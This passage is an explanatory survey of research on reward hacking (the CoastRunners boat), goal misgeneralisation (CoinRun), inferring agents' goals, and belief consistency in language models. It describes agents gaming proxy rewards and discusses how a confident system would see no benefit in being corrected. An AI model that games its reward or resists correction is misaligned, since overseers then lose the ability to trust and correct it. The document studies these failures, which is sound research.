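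That safety disappears once the robot is allowed to act at random. Under the reward that counts the attic and the bedroom, which looked harmless, a robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, scores only 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Call a reward *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value, and call two rewards *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent. The proof relies on the fact that

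J(π) = Σ R(s,a) F(s,a),

where R(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s,a) is how often the policy is expected to do so, with later occasions counting for less. Each reward is therefore like a uniform slope over the space of these frequencies. If two slopes don't face exactly the same way, some small step goes up one and down the other, and random policies leave room for small steps in every direction. It doesn't help to consider only policies that come close to the highest score, since there is still room for small steps among them.

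Skalse and colleagues argue that for a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the original. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies an exception. If the policies' frequencies all lie on one straight line, two non-trivial rewards can only rank the policies in the same order or in reverse. The paper also extends the impossibility result from wrong rewards to wrong models of the world, and shows that large disagreements can still be ruled out over short periods. For example, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 a step and that the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.01 in total variation, a standard measure of distance between distributions. If an agent looks ahead about 11 steps, there are no two policies that the model and the world rank in opposite orders by more than 1 each.

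These theorems show what could go wrong, but Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not necessarily lead to hacking. Their definition is symmetric, so a dishwashing reward counts as hackable partly because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find that policy by accident.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the definition too restrictive and propose another in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human play. A stated reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy gets. The boat fits this definition well, because among people trying to win, hitting more targets presumably goes with getting further along the course, and the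 agent that maximised targets finished less often than they do. A boat that lost a few seconds picking up targets but still raced as well as people do would not count as hacking.

### Leaving out something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask how bad the outcome can be when the stated reward omits part of what people want. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each one. The stated reward depends on only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so past a certain point, raising one attribute requires lowering another.

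Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being start at about 6.4 each, for a utility of 18.8. The proxy rewards only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards them, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, so the proxy looks excellent up to that point. Utility then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

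Here the loss is limited because the omitted attributes can't go below zero. The main theorem says that utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, and it needs stronger assumptions:

- The proxy never changes, and the system optimises it all the way.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states with at least a given utility form a compact set.)
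- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do the damage.

CoastRunners roughly satisfies the first condition but not the third, because a boat can do no worse than fail to finish. The theorem is more worrying when the omitted attribute is something like public health, which can get very bad.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related conclusion with weaker assumptions. They suppose that an agent responds partly to what its evaluators measure and partly to what they want, and prove that it will put too little effort into whatever goes unmeasured. They call this a structural equilibrium rather than a bug that engineers can fix. But the loss may be small. Suppose two tasks matter equally, quality is the square root of effort, and the evaluators measure only the first task. If the agent gives the unmeasured task half the weight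 of the measured one, it divides its effort 80 to 20 instead of 50 to 50, and total quality falls by only about 5 per cent, a much milder failure than that of the racing-game agent.

### Goodhart's law and the right amount of optimisation

These results are examples of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists the four variants that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. At least two apply to the boat. The extremal variant applies because score and progress rise together in ordinary play but not at extreme scores, and the causal variant applies because hitting one of the game's targets does not itself move the boat closer to the finish line.

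*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the effect easy to calculate with a small example in which a program produces one of three answers.

| Answer | Initial probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between quality and reward over the program's initial answers is about 0.88, which most people would consider very good, but the answer with the highest reward is the worst of the three. Suppose training multiplies each probability by e^(λr), where r is the reward and λ is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The average quality starts at 0.74, rises to about 0.86 at λ = 30 as the first answer displaces the second, falls to 0.55 at λ = 200, and then approaches 0.4. This is hacking by Laidlaw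 and colleagues' definition only if the optimisation goes too far.

Theoretical work since 2025 has tried to identify when optimising a proxy stops helping and starts to do harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions on how optimisation changes the outputs, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that the outcome depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. If extremely good results are more common than these errors, selecting for a high proxy score stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, selection first becomes useless and then harmful.

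The most pessimistic result comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider a reward that depends only on outcomes and that the designer fixes in advance, and an agent capable enough to maximise it fully. Such an agent does more harm than one that acts at random, because a random agent is too incompetent to do much damage. They ask how many bits of information about the designer's wishes the reward must contain to be safe, and prove that the number is at least

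(1/a) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))].

Here v is the lowest value that counts as safe, q is roughly the value of maximising an arbitrary reward, and a is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. With v = 0.5, q = 0.001 and a equal to one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. This is about as much data as a novel contains, so the bound is not a practical obstacle.

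Marklund and colleagues conclude that a designer would need a prohibitive amount of data because they suppose that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the designer would need to list millions or billions of them. The theorem is sound, but this alarming conclusion depends on figures that nobody has measured. The argument also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others. A version with clusters of similar outcomes relaxes this assumption, but still treats the clusters as unrelated. People generalise much further, so anyone who knows that the designer dislikes one burning boat knows something about many other outcomes.

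Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. An agent can do better than random behaviour even with a reward that contains little information, if it optimises that reward weakly enough. Laidlaw and colleagues applied the idea by penalising an agent for straying from the states and actions of the base policy. They found that this gave better true reward than the usual penalty on actions alone, both in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control and in training a language model.

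### Treating the score as evidence

All these results assume that the agent takes the stated reward as final. *Inverse Reward Design* drops that assumption. The agent treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. If w is a candidate for the intended reward and w̃ is the stated one, the probability of w is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β V(w, w̃)) / Z(w).

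V(w, w̃) is how good the behaviour produced by w̃ would be, measured by w, in the situations the designer considered. P(w) is the prior probability of w, before the agent sees the stated reward. β represents how competent the designer is at choosing rewards, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer might have stated.

To apply this to the boat, suppose the designer wanted it either to score points or to finish the race, and give these two aims equal prior probability. Suppose also that the designer pictured a course without a lagoon and had three rewards to choose from.

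| Stated reward | Behaviour on the imagined course | Value if points were intended | Value if finishing was intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets hit | Finishes and hits every target | 1 | 1 |
| Finishing | Finishes and skips half the targets | 0.5 | 1 |
| Speed | Runs into the bank | 0 | 0 |

With β = 3, a designer who wanted points would choose to reward targets with probability e³/(e³ + e^1.5 + 1), or about 0.79. One who wanted a finish would do so with probability e³/(2e³ + 1), or about 0.49. After seeing that the stated reward is targets, the boat should therefore assign a probability of 62 per cent to points being the intended aim. The remaining 38 per cent goes to a finish, because rewarding targets would also have produced a finish on the imagined course.

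When the boat comes across the lagoon in the 120-second game, circling is worth 1 if points were intended and 0 if finishing was. Racing is worth 300/360, or 0.83, if points were intended and 1 if finishing was. The boat races because racing is worth about 0.90 on average and circling 0.62. A cautious boat that compares the worst cases also races, since the worst case is 0.83 for racing and 0 for circling.

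*Inverse Reward Design* tested the approach in a simulated world of grass, dirt and lava. The designer's reward didn't account for lava, because the training maps contained none. On the test maps, agents that took the reward literally often drove through lava, while agents that inferred the intended reward and planned for the worst case mostly avoided it. One version imitated CoastRunners, with two sensors whose readings matched in training but not in testing, and the cautious agents went to targets where the readings still matched. A drawback, according to the paper, is that such an agent would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

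### Whether the error has only moved

Circling would have had the higher expected value if the boat's prior had put the probability that points were intended above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. If the prior had given no chance that finishing was intended, even the cautious boat would have circled. *Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior covers something close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), in which the system also asks the designer questions, still requires a prior.

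Wrong assumptions about the designer can do as much damage. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward for each environment and treats these rewards as independent evidence of what the designer wants. Suppose the designer of the boat race pastes the same target score into four similar tracks. An agent that treats this as four independent choices raises its probability that the designer wants points from 50 to 87 per cent, and goes back to circling. OpenAI adopted the CoastRunners score rather than designing it, so the score was weaker evidence of what OpenAI wanted than the formula would suggest.

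The misspecification can move into the prior, but the designer's task is easier because a prior only has to give the right reward a reasonable probability, while a reward taken literally has to be correct. This helps in a case like the boat's, where anyone listing possible aims for a racing game would have included finishing. It helps less when nobody would have thought of the right reward.

The same calculation shows when it is rational for the boat to defer. Suppose it can ask the designer which aim was intended and get a true answer. It would then always pick the right plan, worth 1, instead of racing on a guess, worth 0.90, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the payoff by less than 0.10. If the boat is certain that points were intended, it expects to gain nothing by asking, even if it is wrong. This deference therefore lasts only as long as the system is in doubt, and a system that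 has become confident for bad reasons will expect no benefit from being corrected.

Asking also affects whether the impossibility results apply. An agent that maximises expected value over its candidate rewards behaves as if it had one fixed reward, the average of the candidates, so Marklund and colleagues' theorem can apply to it too. The theorem doesn't cover an agent whose reward keeps changing as the designer responds, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such updating would be enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it is enough in their model if the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in, and never interferes with the person's ability to step in.

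## A game agent that learned to reach the wall instead of the coin

The racing-game agent circled because it was rewarded for the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can also miss the intended aim when its reward is correct. The experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any.

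An agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right beside a wall, learned to reach the coin reliably. When the coin was moved to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random starting points did the same, so this was not an accident of one training run.

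An agent that runs to the right will pick up many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the levels. A program that picked at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.5 per cent, and the agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, although the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

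Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin far less often when just 2 per cent of its training levels had the coin in a random place, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

Running past the coin is a failure by the intended standard. It would also have earned a low score under the original reward if someone had kept calculating it, whereas the boat's circling scored high. It isn't a failure by the training standard, which covers only training conditions, where running right worked perfectly. The coin and the end of the level were always in the same place during training, so the reward couldn't favour one over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and gives an example that doesn't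 involve a game. Suppose engineers train a system to predict labels, and every label is correct. The training still doesn't determine whether the system has learned to predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give.

### How rare the revealing levels can be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of training levels in which the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour, and let ε be how far below the best possible average reward training may stop. If α ≤ ε, some policy meets the training threshold but pursues the wrong goal whenever the two differ, because it loses at most 1 in each of those levels and so at most α on average. For example,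 if the coin is out of place in 1 per cent of levels and training may stop within 0.02 of the best average reward, an agent that never looks for the coin can pass.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese that was usually in one corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of the levels. In another maze, where the cheese was usually on a dish, moving it elsewhere in about 1 per cent of levels was enough to stop the mouse from learning to go to the dish instead. CoinRun's 2 per cent falls between these, so an engineer can't assume that one percentage is safe for every task.

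One proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. An agent that ignores the cheese does worst where the cheese has moved, so it is trained on more of those levels. The strongest version worked at every positive share of such levels tested, down to one in 100,000, but it used the exact value of the best achievable reward. When the method estimated that value from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in a maze with keys and chests. The reward also has to be correct in the rare levels, which designers may not have thought about.

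Armstrong and colleagues resolved the ambiguity differently. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward and hypothesised that the earlier reward had been for either reaching the right-hand end or getting the coin. After a person chose the coin, the agent trained on its own estimate of the reward and got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels. A cautious version that pursued both goals got it in 65.4 per cent. The method is proprietary, but the experiment shows that one answer from a person was enough to supply the missing information.

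Which of the possible goals an agent learns depends partly on how easy each is to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes, some with one goal and most with two in succession. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. The agents tended to follow shape more than colour, and continued to favour features of their first goal after training on the second. In an older experiment by Langosco and colleagues, however, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, so agents do not consistently favour either shape or colour. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and used a single network design.

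Brown and Young's agents nearly pass the consistency test. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that an agent picks A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training had rewarded consistent choices between unfamiliar objects.

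### Attributing a goal

An observer has to say what the CoinRun agent is aiming at before applying the own-aim standard to it. Under Dennett's *intentional stance*, people are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when this helps them predict what it does. Assuming that the agent wants to get to the right predicts its behavior well in every level, while assuming that it wants the coin works just as well in the training levels but much worse in the others.

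MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. For a single decision among n actions, with U the utility of action d in situation s, the measure is

max over β of E[ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)], where π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β U(d, s)).

Here π_β is the prediction for an agent that pursues U with competence β and is otherwise as random as possible. The measure is how much better π_β predicts the real agent than a random guess does, using the value of β that predicts it best. For example, suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, and a random guess scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69.

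If the CoinRun agent started in the middle of a corridor and always went right, it would score 0.69 for the goal of reaching the right-hand end, wherever the coin was. For the goal of reaching the coin, it would score 0.69 if the coin was always on the right, but 0 if the coin was on the left half the time. The measure therefore depends on the situations in which someone applies it, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. It also depends on which outcomes count as goals. Any agent that acts without randomness gets the top score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, just as the spinning robot maximised a utility function made to fit it.

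Another approach is to consider what the agent would do if the outcome were going to happen anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for it, provided that the other action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys his neighbour's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

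The equivalent test for the CoinRun agent would be to give it the coin at the start and see whether it still runs. A trained network can't respond to a guarantee it can't perceive, so an experimenter would have to show it the change or train it further. Ward and colleagues also prove that their behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs, but they assume that the agent responds optimally to such changes. The proof therefore gives no assurance about an agent that may be irrational.

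Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective, because an observer can always describe a goal more finely. A mouse heading for cheese may want this piece, any piece or an end to its hunger. The CoinRun agent may be heading for the wall, for the right-hand edge or away from where it started. They are right that the list of candidate goals comes from the observer. But when two candidates predict different behaviour, the result of an experiment that tests them doesn't depend on the observer.

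### Three readings of one run

Suppose the agent runs past a coin, reaches the wall and stays there. At least three accounts fit.

| Reading | Goal | How the goal leads to action | Own-aim standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational wall-seeker | Reach the wall | Takes the moves that lead to the wall | Rational |
| Irrational coin-seeker | Get the coin | Runs right wherever the coin is | Irrational |
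| Set of habits | None | Each kind of screen triggers a movement | Arational |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that we can't decide between such accounts from behaviour alone. The paper is about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any agent. Let R be a reward function, which represents the agent's goal, and let π be the agent's policy. A *planner* p turns a goal into a policy, so that p(R) = π, and it includes all the agent's skill and biases. The theorem says that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever goal it is given. The irrational coin-seeker in the table has a planner of this kind.

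More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already supposes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. One might hope that the simplest account is the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its goal. Anyone with such a description can work out the policy by applying the planner to the goal, which takes only a short extra instruction. So no account can be much simpler than a description of the policy itself. But some absurd accounts are almost that simple:

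- The agent has no goal, and its planner always produces π.
- The agent's goal is to do exactly what π does, and it takes whichever action pays most at once.
- The agent's goal is to avoid doing what π does, and it always takes the worst action for that goal.

An account with sensible goals and recognisable biases takes more words. Reversing both the goal and the planner in any account also produces another that is about as simple and fits the behaviour equally well. For example, an agent that goes to the wall may want to reach it and be good at doing so, or may want to avoid it and be perfectly bad at doing so. MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish these two explanations either, because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69.

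The simplicity argument is only partly formal, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one. They conclude that an observer must bring in *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible goal or mistake, and that these can't come from the observations. People often make such assumptions about each other. In CoinRun, a natural assumption is that an agent able to time its jumps over moving enemies could also walk to a coin beside it if it wanted the coin. This assumption about skill is reasonable and makes the coin-seeker unlikely, but the run itself doesn't show that it is true.

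### Tests that would separate them

Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with a permeable end wall. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. On all 114 occasions when this agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. On this evidence, the agent was heading right and a solid wall merely stopped it, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as heading for the place where the coin used to be.

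The training method uses two networks with shared lower layers. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic guides learning by estimating how much reward to expect. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the coin made no clear difference to it. Because the actor chooses moves without the critic, it seems better to say that the acting system had either the goal or the habit of going right than to treat the critic's estimates as the agent's values. If they were its values, the agent acted against them each time it went through the wall, and was irrational by its own standard.

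The agent might still want coins but fail to recognise one away from a wall, in which case its mistake would lie in its beliefs. Researchers could test this by looking for the coin's position in the network's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this approach to judge agents against their own picture of their surroundings. If the network encodes the coin's position and the agent still runs past, a false belief about the coin's location can't explain the mistake. The same paper lists the conditions under which behaviour alone can identify a goal. One is that the agent pursues its goal optimally, which rules out in advance the possibility that it seeks coins irrationally.

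An experimenter could separate a goal of getting to the right from a habit of running right by building levels where an obstacle blocks the way and the only route around it begins with a long detour to the left. An agent with the goal should take the detour, while one with the habit should push against the obstacle. An agent that failed might still have the goal but lack the skill, so the experimenter could train a second agent with coins in varied places. If it managed the same detours to reach a coin, similar training could evidently produce the skill, and habit would become the better explanation for the first agent's failure.

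Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing one of a list of goals with how probable it is if the agent is a "device", which follows a fixed rule from what it observes to what it does. The agent misgeneralises if goals explain the path better and the reward is low, although *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify how low. The method worked on artificial paths in a small grid. A path to the goal's old location was millions of times more probable if the agent was pursuing a listed goal, while a path that imitated lost skill was somewhat more probable if the agent was a device. But the calculation becomes impractical in large environments, and an agent that only ran right could easily count as a device, because "go right whatever you see" is a fixed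 rule.

### Blaming the shift or the training

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a measure that takes the true reward as given and doesn't require knowing the agent's goal. Q(s, a) is the total reward that follows if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays perfectly afterwards. An action a° is perfectly rational if it has the highest Q in deployment, and any other action a has a loss of Q(s, a°) − Q(s, a). The expected losses over a whole run add up to the agent's *rational value risk*.

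In CoinRun, with the coin worth 1, the risk is the difference between a perfect player's expected reward and the agent's. If a perfect player always got the coin, Armstrong and colleagues' agent would have a risk of about 0.41 in the test levels, where it got the coin 59 per cent of the time. In training its risk was presumably close to zero. The difference between the two risks is the *rational risk gap*, which Qian and colleagues divide into two parts. The *extrinsic* part comes from changes in the environment between training and deployment. The *intrinsic* part comes from learning from a limited number of training episodes, and would exist even if the environment stayed the same.

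They prove that the extrinsic part is at most

L H W(p₀†, p₀) + H² L (K + 1) W(p†, p).

H is the number of steps in a run, p₀ describes the starting situations, and p describes how actions change the situation. The dagger marks deployment. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. L and K limit how sharply values and situations can change. The bound on the intrinsic part rises as the functions the agent can learn become more flexible. One term in that bound shrinks as the number of training episodes grows, but other terms may not.

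Moving the coin changes the starting situation but not the rules of movement, so in CoinRun the shift enters the bound through W(p₀†, p₀). This correctly identifies the source of the shift but doesn't explain why the agent failed. If 2 per cent of the training levels come from the test distribution, that distance falls by exactly 2 per cent, and so does the bound. The agent's behaviour improved far more than that, because a few levels that separated the coin from the wall were enough to change what it learned to pursue.

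Qian and colleagues studied a different kind of shift. They trained agents on two standard tasks, driving a taxi and walking along a cliff, where the environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one, and then tested them without the interference. More interference in training led to a larger gap. Penalizing large network weights reduced the gap from 35 to 15 in the taxi task and from 207 to 150 in the cliff task, though the taxi results varied widely between runs. These results suggest how to prepare an agent for a change in how reliably its controls work, but they don't show that the same penalty would stop an agent from learning to run right.

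Qian and colleagues measure an agent's actions, not whether it acts rationally by its own aim. They accept that an agent may be rational given its own beliefs even when its actions are objectively poor. The wall-seeker, the coin-seeker and the set of habits would all have a risk of 0.41.

The measure also matches the intended standard only if the true reward captures the intended aim. If the true reward were the racing game's score, a boat that circled perfectly would have no risk. The main theorem assumes the same reward in training and deployment. An extension lets the two differ by up to φ at each step, which adds H(H + 1)φ to the bound for a run of H steps. Armstrong and colleagues' version of CoinRun limits runs to 1,000 steps, so a difference of 0.001 per step would add 1,001 to the bound for a full run. Qian and colleagues cap the reward at 1 per step, so an agent could earn at most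 1,000 in that run, and the bound would no longer rule anything out.

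## A language model that affirms a claim and its denial

Suppose someone asks a language model, "Is it true that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis?" The model gives a probability of 56 per cent to "yes", 14 per cent to "no", and 30 per cent to other replies, such as advice to see a doctor. In a fresh conversation, the model is asked, "Is it true that cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis?" It gives 54 per cent to "yes" and 36 per cent to "no". The model is more likely than not to affirm the claim when asked about it, and the same is true of the claim's denial.

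These figures are invented, but Hofweber and colleagues think a model could well affirm both a claim and its denial if its training text is inconsistent enough. A person who sincerely gave both answers would be irrational, but the model is irrational only if it has beliefs, or something like them, that ought to be consistent with each other.

### Whether the model believes anything

Hofweber and colleagues find one quick argument that language models have beliefs too simple. The argument is that models can correctly answer that Paris is the capital of France, so they know it, and whatever knows something also believes it. But a model might carry information in the way that snow does when a walker learns about the local wildlife from tracks in it, even though the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife.

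Some philosophers go further and argue that a model's internal states represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), defend the view that patterns of activity inside a model refer to objects and can be true or false. Hofweber and colleagues grant this for the sake of argument, but point out that a state can represent the world without being a belief, as imagining does. Their case against beliefs in some models then runs as follows:

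1. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a state is a belief only if being false is enough to make it defective.
2. A base model, which has had only pre-training, has the task of matching the probabilities of words in its training text.
3. Its internal states are there to help with that task, so they are defective only if they make its predictions worse.
4. A false state can make predictions better, so being false is not enough to make any of these states defective.
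5. A base model therefore has no beliefs. Norms of consistency for beliefs don't apply to it, and it is arational.

The fourth step holds because a model can lower its loss by predicting popular errors. If most people who write about knuckles think that cracking them is harmful, a model with an accurate picture of joints might predict their writing less well than one with a false picture, unless it also represented what people wrongly believe.

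According to Hofweber and colleagues, developers can give a model beliefs in three ways. They can train it further on ratings that reward truthful answers, so that its internal states are partly there to produce truths. They can connect it to a camera or another sense, so that its states respond to what is in front of it. Or they can pre-train it on text that they chose because it was true. Text that merely happens to be true is not enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do. Two developers could therefore train identical models on the same text, and only the one who chose the text for its truth would get a model with beliefs. So even on this argument, what a model is for depends partly on the developer's purpose, not just on the training process.

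A more sceptical paper, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), argues that such further training, called fine-tuning, changes nothing. On its account, developers are still training the model to predict tokens, so any beliefs the model has are about statistical correlations between tokens. Both answers about knuckles could then express correct beliefs, each about what usually follows its question. But this describes fine-tuning too narrowly. When raters reward an answer for being true, the reward doesn't depend on which token came next in any text, so even an answer that nobody has written before can earn it.

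In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict its outputs, and avoid the question of standards. They find that it does help for highly capable models, and that the predictions generally improve as models become more capable. This is good evidence that talk of belief is useful, but it doesn't show that a false state in the model is defective, because a state could guide behaviour very predictably even if its only function is to help predict text.

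### Measuring how strongly a model believes something

Before anyone can call the two answers inconsistent, they need a way to get from the probability of a word to a *credence*, which is how strongly someone believes a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability of "yes" won't do by itself. The model might also agree by answering "sure" or "indeed", and it might avoid the question altogether. Hofweber and colleagues therefore define the model's credence in a claim p as

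cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Here as(p) is the total probability of replies that assent to p after the question "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) is the total for replies that dissent. Counting only "yes" and "no" gives an approximate credence of 0.56/(0.56 + 0.14), or 0.80, for the claim about knuckles and 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36), or 0.60, for its denial. A rational believer's credences in a claim and its denial add up to 1, but these add up to 1.4. The definition allows this by design, because if it set the credence in the denial to one minus the credence in the claim, no model could break the rule.

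Dividing by the total hides how often a model avoids the question. A model that avoids it 99 times in 100, and otherwise answers "yes" four times as often as "no", also gets a credence of 0.80, although it rarely commits to either answer. Hofweber and colleagues also accept that the formula measures only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

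*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) raises another difficulty. A model can express 80 per cent confidence in an answer by giving it a probability of 0.8, or by always replying that it is 80 per cent sure. Nobody knows which a given model does, and training on human ratings encourages the second. The formula measures only the first. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately exclude phrases like "I am quite sure" from the calculation so that they can ask separately whether a model's stated confidence matches its credence.

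The two answers about knuckles might also come from a habit of answering "yes" rather than from conflicting beliefs. Suppose the model really has consistent credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and the habit adds 0.2 to each. The measured figures would then be 0.80 and 0.60. An experimenter could check this by asking the model to reply "A" if the claim is true and "B" if it is false, then swapping the letters. If the measured credences now added up to 1, the inconsistency would come from the habit rather than the beliefs.

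Alternatively, the model may have no single set of beliefs. Hase and colleagues describe the view that language models simulate the many people who wrote their training text, so that only the characters they imitate have beliefs. The model might imitate a worried grandmother when answering the first question and a rheumatologist when answering the second. Each character would be consistent, and the contradiction would be no more irrational than an argument between two characters in a play.

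### Why a believer should be consistent

If the model does have credences and truth is their aim, there is a mathematical argument that 0.80 and 0.60 are the wrong ones to have. The *Brier score* measures how far credences are from the truth. It takes 1 as the right credence for a true claim and 0 for a false one, squares each error and adds up the squares, so a lower score is better. If the claim about knuckles is true, the model's score is

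(1 − 0.80)² + (0 − 0.60)² = 0.40.

| Credence in the claim and in its denial | Score if the claim is true | Score if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

Credences of 0.60 and 0.40 are more accurate than the model's own whether the claim is true or false. The model could therefore become more accurate without learning anything about joints, just by subtracting 0.2 from each credence. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that break the rules of probability, some others that obey them are more accurate whatever the facts are. No other credences are more accurate than 0.60 and 0.40 in both cases, since any change that improves the score in one case makes it worse in the other.

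As the last row of the table shows, consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. If cracking your knuckles did cause arthritis, credences of 0.10 and 0.90 would be consistent but much less accurate than the model's. In practice, though, inconsistent answers do seem more likely to be wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probability judgments of seven leading models obey the law of total probability, which requires that the probability of an event equal the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. The best and worst models differed in coherence by a factor of about 4.5. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular questions, was unrelated to how long the model reasoned, and was a sign that the model's answer was wrong.

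Joyce's argument gives a model a reason to be consistent only if its credences aim at truth. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that consistency norms apply to models fine-tuned for truthfulness as much as to people, but don't generally apply to base models.

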